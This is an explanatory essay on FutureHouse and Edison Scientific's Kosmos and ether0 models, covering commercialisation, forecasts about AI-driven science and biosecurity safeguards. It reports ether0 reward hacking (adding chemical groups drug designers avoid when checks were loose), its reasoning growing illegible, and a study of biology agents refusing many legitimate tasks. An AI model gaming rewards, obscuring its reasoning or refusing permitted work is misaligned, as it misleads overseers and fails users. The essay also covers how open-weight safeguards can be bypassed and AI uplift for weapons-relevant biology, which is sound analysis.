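In March 2025 Rodriques told Duoto that FutureHouse operated as a nonprofit because he did not want to get stuck in a "commercialization cycle", in which the need to sell products affects the quality of the technology. He also said he expected commercial demand to eventually require a for-profit spinout, which came less than eight months later.

In *Announcing Edison Scientific*, Rodriques and White (2025) wrote that users had inundated them with requests for more access since May, and that senior executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had shown interest. They thought that building payment systems and supporting customers was the wrong use of charitable money, and that a company could raise much more capital. Part of the FutureHouse team moved to Edison, which took over the public platform, while the nonprofit kept working on basic research. The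 two founders would run both organisations "for the time being", with strict controls against self-dealing and conflicts of interest, though they did not describe those controls. The Milken Institute's 2026 speaker biography, *Samuel Rodriques*, still lists him as chief executive of both organisations.

Edison raised $70 million in December 2025, at a valuation of $250 million according to Bloomberg's Rachel Metz. In *We Raised $70M to Accelerate Science*, Rodriques and White (2025) named the heads of several leading AI companies among the investors. They said academics would keep getting 650 free credits a month, enough for three Kosmos runs, though they could not promise this forever. In May 2026 Edison replaced the monthly credits with a one-time grant of 2,000, enough for ten runs. Rodriques (2026), in *Building AI-Native Biopharma*, promised a new free tier within a few months.

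He announced that change alongside a partnership with the drug company Incyte, which will first use Kosmos to find and validate drug targets. Incyte's head of research saw an opportunity for the company's data to help train Kosmos, according to Fierce Biotech's *Incyte inks deal with Edison Scientific to train AI through drug discovery*. In June Edison Scientific (2026) announced that it would create biotech companies with the investor Population Health Partners, starting with a drug candidate that has reached clinical trials.

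The Kosmos in these deals is very different from the 2025 version, which treated every question as a research project. White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026) recall in *How We Built Kosmos* that when someone asked if they could take two Claritin allergy tablets in one day, the old version built a complex model of how the body processes the drug. The new version chats with its users, takes feedback as it works, and can run inside a company's own computer systems. Rodriques wrote that Edison had validated it by reproducing key stages in the development of an immune drug, up to a mid-stage clinical trial. He gave no results, and retracing past decisions is easier than making them before the outcome is known.

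White (2026), in *How to build agents for scientific discovery in 2026*, reported that Edison's platform had 65,000 users and more than two million queries, which are good signs of demand. The Milken biography credits Kosmos with more than 10,000 novel findings since its launch. That number is hard to interpret because, according to Mitchener and colleagues, no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and important. Experts would have had to check each one by hand.

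Edison's later research news has been about tools. In July 2026, *Announcing Edison Advances* (White, Skarlinski and Hinks, 2026) reported that staff had directed Kosmos to help build a model that reads drawings of molecules in patents. In October the company updated its results for BixBench3, a benchmark whose computational biology tasks are the size of a whole research study, according to Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks*. Kosmos has a new open-source competitor, OpenScientist. *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenScientist completes in minutes analyses that take people months. Roberts also co-authored the Kosmos report.

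Drug companies' needs now shape Kosmos, and academics get less free use of it than they did at launch. Rodriques originally worried that selling the technology would make it worse, but none of this shows that selling Kosmos has done so.

### The forecasts in order

In November 2023 Rodriques gave FutureHouse ten years to build semi-autonomous AIs for research. Two years later he and White wrote that their original vision felt "immediately within reach". Ten years was too cautious for desk work, since Kosmos can already work through the night without help. But Kosmos does not meet FutureHouse's stricter test for a finished AI scientist, because it cannot carry out physical experiments by itself. To pass, a system given only a scientific quest must form hypotheses, conduct experiments, analyse the data and write the paper.

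In 2024 Rodriques told Freethink that AI would make high-quality discoveries within two to three years. Whether that has come true depends on how much credit one gives to Robin's and Kosmos's findings, most of which still need laboratory or clinical tests. Around the same time he began saying that agents would generate most of the scientific community's good hypotheses by 2026 or 2027. In December 2025 he told Hard Fork that he had thought he was overhyping when he first made this prediction. By then he called 2026 ambitious but thought 2027 might be realistic.

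That forecast is hard to check, because someone would have to decide which hypotheses are good and trace where each came from. It also fits poorly with Rodriques's remarks in the same interview that AI had changed scientists' work surprisingly little and that most laboratories would probably carry on as before for a while. Biologists often don't fully know why an experiment works, so they are reluctant to change a method that works. In May 2025 he could easily imagine agents speeding up most of scientists' desk work within a year or two, which slow adoption also makes less likely.

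Rodriques is more cautious than the heads of the largest AI companies about how soon AI will help cure diseases. The Hard Fork hosts asked him about predictions from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI would let people cure all or most diseases within a decade or two. "A decade is crazy," Rodriques replied. He called 30 years very plausible, but added that nobody knows whether curing every disease is possible. Eight days earlier, Edison had published its own goal of curing all diseases by mid-century.

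### What slows biology down

Clinical trials are his main reason for caution. Researchers can cure a huge number of diseases in mice, but learning what works in people takes much longer. If a drug that completely stopped ageing existed today, he said, nobody would know for about ten years, because people age too slowly to show the difference sooner. Removing all regulation would not solve the problem, because someone would still have to make enough of the drug at high purity, find willing patients, treat them and wait.

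He also thinks that some of the necessary knowledge does not exist yet. AI can make discoveries from existing data, but he does not expect anyone to ask a future GPT-7 how to cure Alzheimer's and get the answer. He argued that even infinite intelligence could not work out certain facts about the world without experiments.

Robots might eventually run those experiments, but he told Duoto that they perceive too little. A biologist tilts a tube towards the light to see what is in it, which is difficult for a robot with a camera. In his own laboratory, a broken gasket once leaked a chemical into the cell cultures and interfered with the results. He thought a robot without good senses would find such a fault extremely hard to detect.

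Rodriques also distinguishes one-off experiments from assembly lines. A factory that makes 100,000 cars can use specialised robots, while someone building a first car needs a machine shop. He thinks basic research is mostly like building the first car, so he expects general-purpose robots, perhaps humanoid ones, to suit it better. In December 2025 he said laboratory robots would be transformative but the technology was "not at all there yet".

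Specialised robots may be more adaptable than the car comparison suggests. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes Eve, a robot at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Researchers designed Eve for drug discovery, then added language models and automated reasoning and used it to study brewer's yeast. It could identify questions, recommend experiments and evaluate the outcomes with minimal human help. But yeast is easy to grow, and Eve is still far from being a robot that can work in any biology laboratory.

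### Would faster analysis speed up science?

Robin and Kosmos also prompted a more general objection. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, argues that these systems speed up the parts of research that were already quick. Grants take 12 to 18 months, breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and so do approvals for work on people and animals. Blekhman applies Amdahl's law, a principle from engineering. If a task takes up a fraction p of a project's time and becomes s times faster, the new duration, as a share of the old one, is

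(1 − p) + p / s

If reading and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time and become 100 times faster, the project still takes about 95% as long as before.

The 5% is an illustration, and the true share varies. Rodriques spent six months at the end of his PhD at his desk, analysing data and reading papers, which is the work he wants Kosmos to do. If such work took up half a project's time, the same speed-up would nearly halve the project's length.

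Rodriques agrees that clinical trials are the bottleneck in medicine, but he thinks AI can help people choose better ones. Trials can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and he finds it absurd to think that companies plan every one as well as current knowledge allows. Amdahl's law leaves out this benefit because it assumes that a project's steps stay the same and only get faster. His argument is plausible, but it needs evidence that drugs chosen with AI succeed more often in trials, and Edison's partnerships are too recent to provide it.

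Blekhman also cites Capable, a start-up that says it can go from AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. To work this fast, it built its own mouse facility, gets protocols approved in advance and keeps veterinarians on standby. The example supports a view Blekhman and Rodriques largely share, that faster thinking will not help medicine much unless experiments also get faster or better.

Amodei is more optimistic and predicts, in a passage that Blekhman quotes, that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Rodriques accepted that there is a reasonable case for this, because researchers might learn to judge treatments by biomarkers (measurable signs in the body, such as the level of a protein in the blood) without waiting for a full trial. He named this as one way he could be wrong about the decade. Otherwise, he attributed such forecasts partly to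 hype and partly to unfamiliarity with practical matters such as scaling up drug production, but not to bad faith.

### The work left for people

For now, people choose the question, gather the data and check the conclusions. Rodriques said that Kosmos users must first spend a long time understanding what a run found, and then test it with further analysis or experiments. He added that a friend's work would need checking too, and that checking is always much faster than doing the work. He expects less manual checking "pretty soon". Zitnik imagines a lasting division of labour in which scientists choose the experiments while AI keeps comparing hypotheses with the results.

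Mitchener and colleagues wrote that Kosmos should assist scientists, not replace them. But FutureHouse also promises that one researcher with an AI scientist can do what used to take a whole team. Laboratories could respond by doing more research or by employing fewer people. Rodriques expects them to do more research, because he believes there is far more science to do than scientists to do it.

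He is less sure whether AI can replace the mistakes people make. He told Hard Fork that new graduate students have no idea what to do, so they try things no expert would, and science benefits. He guessed that AI systems would make useful mistakes too, but said nobody knows yet.

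## 2023 to 2026: misuse, biosecurity and the safeguards adopted

People check an AI scientist's findings for honest mistakes. Misuse is a different problem, because someone with harmful aims would want the findings to be right. Most of Rodriques's known comments on misuse are in a few short passages from 2023 to 2025.

### A nonprofit's promise

FutureHouse's agents grew partly out of safety testing. White told Duoto that around October 2022 he was red-teaming GPT-4, trying to provoke harmful or faulty behaviour to expose its weaknesses. He saw that language models gave much better answers when they could use tools such as a calculator or chemistry software, and this work led to ChemCrow. A more accurate chemistry assistant is dual use, meaning that it is useful to chemists but could also help someone make something harmful.

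When Rodriques announced FutureHouse in November 2023, he wrote that as a nonprofit it had "a unique ability to prioritize responsible use of AI", which it would need to speed up science without "empowering bad actors". He did not explain where this ability came from. Elsewhere in the post he wrote that FutureHouse was free to ignore short-term, money-making targets such as drugs, so he may have meant that it could delay or restrict a risky product. But he also wanted to give people worldwide access to scientific expertise, and wider access makes it harder to know who is using a system and why.

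### "Into the world"

Rodriques made his fullest known statement on biosecurity, the prevention of deliberate or accidental harm from biological agents, in March 2025, when Duoto asked him what people get wrong about FutureHouse's work. He said that some people who worry about biosecurity assume FutureHouse's systems will be dangerous. He likes to remind them that in biology "you have to bring things into the world", meaning that a harmful design on a computer cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it.

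Rodriques said that FutureHouse wants to manipulate human biology to cure disease, and that people who can manipulate biology "can also create things that are very dangerous". He said his team thinks about this a lot, but he named no safeguards.

### Monitoring the public agents

Three months later, Rodriques and White (2025) wrote in *ether0*, a post about a new chemistry model, that FutureHouse already monitored and filtered the agents on its public platform. They did not say what the filters block or how often the filters are wrong.

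Filters vary widely. Wintermute and 15 colleagues (2026) gave biology agents 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 fictional ones that looked like real research but concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Many refused legitimate tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. The most common cause of refusal was a filter that the model's provider applied before the agent started reasoning.

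This may affect Kosmos too, since it relies on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Those companies' filters could block some harmful requests whatever Edison does, but also some ordinary biology requests.

### How FutureHouse trained ether0

FutureHouse can monitor only the software it runs itself. Its model ether0, the subject of the June 2025 post, has open weights, so anyone can download it, run it privately and modify it. FutureHouse released ether0 under a permissive licence and added it to its chemistry agent, Phoenix, so the same model is available with or without monitoring.

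The model has 24 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It takes a question in English, writes out its reasoning and answers with a molecule or a reaction in SMILES, a code that represents chemical structures as text. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, describe how they built it from Mistral Small, a general-purpose model, using 640,730 chemistry problems. Some problems asked for a molecule with a certain formula, others for a small change that would make a molecule dissolve more easily. The training had four stages:

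1. The team had another model, DeepSeek-R1, attempt some of the problems, and trained Mistral to imitate 14,021 shortened examples of its reasoning. Many of the answers were wrong, but the aim at this stage was only to teach the model to reason before answering.
2. They trained seven specialists by reinforcement learning, each on one task or a group of related tasks.
3. They collected 186,010 of the specialists' solutions, after removing incoherent reasoning, and used them to train a single model.
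4. That model practised all the tasks together for four days on 384 processors.

In the reinforcement learning stages, the model answers the same question several times. Each answer i gets a reward r_i, usually 1 if it is correct and in the right format and 0 otherwise. The training program then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

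It makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every A is zero and the model learns almost nothing from the question. Such questions could make up 90% of a batch, so the team kept a stock of questions that had recently produced both right and wrong answers, and drew part of each batch from it.

### What ether0 could do

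The ether0 model beat the general-purpose models it was compared with, including versions of Claude and OpenAI's o1, on every type of question that required it to construct its own answer. It also beat four chemists, though they had to work without databases or web search. Its lead disappeared on multiple-choice questions, where it scored 50.1% and o1 scored 52.2%. The general-purpose models were the leading ones of early 2025, so the comparison is now old.

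Narayanan and colleagues also compared ether0 with the Molecular Transformer, a program built specifically to predict the products of chemical reactions. After 46,000 training examples, ether0 predicted 70% of reactions correctly. The Molecular Transformer had reached 64.1% with nearly 480,000 examples, and it stayed below 30% when the team retrained it on ether0's smaller dataset. But ether0 had an advantage, because Mistral had already learned some chemistry from ordinary text. The result still matters for safety because it suggests that a small group can turn a free general model into a strong specialized one with a modest amount of data. Rodriques and White hoped that others would do the same in many more sciences.

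When the checks on its answers were too loose, the model met its targets by adding chemical groups that drug designers avoid. The team then accepted a molecule only if all its rings and small clusters of atoms had appeared in known molecules. In 2023 Rodriques had expected an AI scientist to be a step towards "better-aligned" systems. This is a small example of the opposite, because the model got better at earning rewards without doing what its makers wanted.

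Rodriques and White found that the model's reasoning also became stranger and harder to follow the longer they trained it. It mixed languages, left out parts of molecules and invented words such as "reductamol", which makes it harder to check what the model is doing by reading its reasoning. Some chemists found the reasoning helpful and others could not use it.

### The safety work on ether0

By the end of the fourth stage, the model could help users with unsafe chemistry, so FutureHouse added a final round of training that taught it to refuse such requests. According to FutureHouse's model card, *ether0*, this round covered the first two lists of chemicals controlled under the Chemical Weapons Convention and common malicious requests, such as those about explosives and poisons.

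The team wrote three kinds of question. Some were obviously unsafe. Others concerned known chemical weapons but had the same form as ordinary training tasks, so the model could not rely on the wording alone. The rest were harmless questions that the model was supposed to answer despite their alarming words, such as a request for a compound with no deadly properties. For each unsafe question, the team added an example of a good refusal to the model's own four attempts and gave the refusal a reward of 1. If the attempts earned nothing, only the refusal had a positive advantage A, so training made refusals more likely. The team mixed in ordinary chemistry problems to preserve the model's skills.

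After 120 training steps, ether0 refused 80% of unsafe questions, and its chemistry scores hardly changed. That is an improvement, but the model still failed to refuse one in five, and someone who has downloaded it can reword a question as often as they like without anyone noticing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues explain that further training can also weaken the safeguards on open-weight models.

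The case for releasing ether0 therefore depends mostly on how little harm it could do without its safeguards. The first of two arguments in the *ether0* card is that, although the model can change how toxic a molecule is, the structures of toxic and narcotic compounds are generally known already. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) offers some support for this. It tested how well language models predict toxicity, and the highest score, 62.9%, went to Llama-3.3-70B, another model that anyone can download. So ether0 did not introduce this ability to open models. But the argument applies only to known compounds, and FutureHouse promoted ether0 for its skill at designing new ones.

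The second argument concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and find hard to write down. According to the card, ether0 helps no more with purifying a compound or producing it in quantity than a web search or a similar-sized language model would. This is plausible, since the model does badly on textbook chemistry and cannot hold a conversation. But a user could take a molecule from ether0 to a more capable general model and ask it about the practical steps.

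### LAB-Bench as a danger test

FutureHouse had also, perhaps unintentionally, given other developers a way to test their models for biological risks. In 2024, OpenAI used the protocol and cloning questions from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench to assess its o1-preview model. The model did at least as well as experts on the protocol questions. It did worse on the cloning questions, but the experts had software that the model lacked, so a novice with both the model and the software might have done better than the model alone.

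The US and UK AI Safety Institutes also used LAB-Bench to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A company selling a research assistant wants a high score on the benchmark, but that score would be less reassuring to a safety tester than a low one.

Low scores are also easier to interpret than high ones. A model that cannot spot a planted error is unlikely to be much help to someone whose experiment has failed. A high score shows that the model can answer the questions, but not that a person using it would succeed in a laboratory. It may not even show general ability. FutureHouse's small Llama model overtook Claude on the DNA sequence questions partly because FutureHouse had trained it on questions of the same type, and it remained a much weaker model overall. General-purpose models now beat people on some of the original tasks, so LAB-Bench can offer little reassurance about misuse.

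Companies still test for this kind of ability. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), for example, has a section on dual-use capabilities. But safety testers have moved on to harder tasks. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, Donoughe announced that he was leaving his post as head of AI at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for all the leading AI companies, and his colleague Ben Mueller described its newer tests. One, ABC-Bench, measures whether agents can carry out technical steps involved in assembling viral DNA. Biologists with PhDs averaged 24%, and the leading models matched or beat them. Another test covers both harmless and dual-use biology, and experts score under 15% on it. SecureBio keeps a third test for independent assessments and does not license it openly, which also makes it harder for developers to train on the questions.

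### How much of a barrier is physical work?

Rodriques's remark to Duoto and the ether0 card rely on related but different barriers. One is the need for materials, equipment and a place to work, and the other is the need for skill. AI cannot supply the materials, but it might replace some of the skill by giving good advice when an experiment fails.

FutureHouse's experience suggests that both barriers are real. Robin could outline an experiment but could not write a protocol precise enough to follow, and people had to grow the cells and choose a substitute when they did not have the material it suggested. A written protocol would not have mentioned a fault like the leaking gasket in Rodriques's laboratory. These examples come from difficult research, though, and a person following an established method would have fewer surprises.

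Controlled trials can test the barrier directly by giving novices the same laboratory work with and without AI. Donoughe considers such trials essential but warns that they will overestimate performance in some ways and badly underestimate it in others. He thinks researchers also need to observe how people and AI work together in ordinary laboratories, where conditions are messier.

Donoughe also concludes that tacit knowledge matters less than many people think, because scientists in SecureBio's studies tended to overestimate their own abilities and how hard it would be to put their knowledge into words. Mueller reports a physical test that supports this view. A liquid-handling robot carried out a protocol written by an AI system, and sequencing confirmed that the robot had assembled the intended DNA. This is good evidence that AI can write instructions precise enough for a machine, whereas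 in 2025 Robin could not write instructions precise enough for people. But assembling DNA is only one step, and it suits a robot better than most laboratory work does.

People who already have laboratory skills are a bigger problem for the argument, because advice from an AI system could save them time on the parts they do not know. An 80,000 Hours podcast episode that Rob Wiblin recorded in January 2026 with Richard Moulange, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, discusses Anthropic research in which biologists with PhD-level training became meaningfully better at weapons-relevant tasks when they had AI assistance. The effect grew with each new generation of models.

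Concern has also grown more widely. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) summarises the International AI Safety Report, to which 100 experts contributed. It says the report moved from describing concerning capabilities in its 2025 edition to describing concrete developments in 2026, but it is sceptical of the report's claims about AI co-scientists.

Rodriques wants to make physical work easier. In the interview where he relied on the physical barrier, he also told Duoto that AI would be "way better" than people at running large automated experiments, partly because it can keep track of dozens of conditions at once. The general-purpose robots he hopes for would remove more of the barrier, though in December 2025 he thought they were far from ready. His argument is therefore reasonable for now, at least for people without laboratory training, but it will stop being true if his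 plans succeed.

If making things is the hard part, it is also a sensible place for safeguards. Companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers request, and one of the senior researchers Mueller introduces has worked on such screening. Screening could protect against the misuse in biology of open models like ether0 as well as monitored ones, because it does not depend on which software produced the design. It would not help with a chemical that can be made without DNA.

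### Does the nonprofit argument apply to Edison?

Edison took over the public platform in November 2025, five months after FutureHouse said it monitored and filtered its agents there. If Rodriques was right in 2023 that being a nonprofit gave FutureHouse a unique ability to put responsible use first, Edison lacks that ability. It has investors and customers, and it could lose business if a filter blocks too much ordinary biology. Kosmos can now also run inside a customer's own systems, where Edison may see less of what people ask Kosmos to do.

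But the 2023 argument was weaker than it sounded. The nonprofit itself released ether0's weights, which it cannot take back. Publishing fits a research charity's mission, whereas a company usually has a commercial reason to keep its models private, which makes them easier to monitor and correct. Edison also sells mainly to drug companies, which are easier to identify than anonymous users of a free website. Neither legal form guarantees responsible use, which will depend more on Edison's rules about who may use Kosmos and how well it enforces them.
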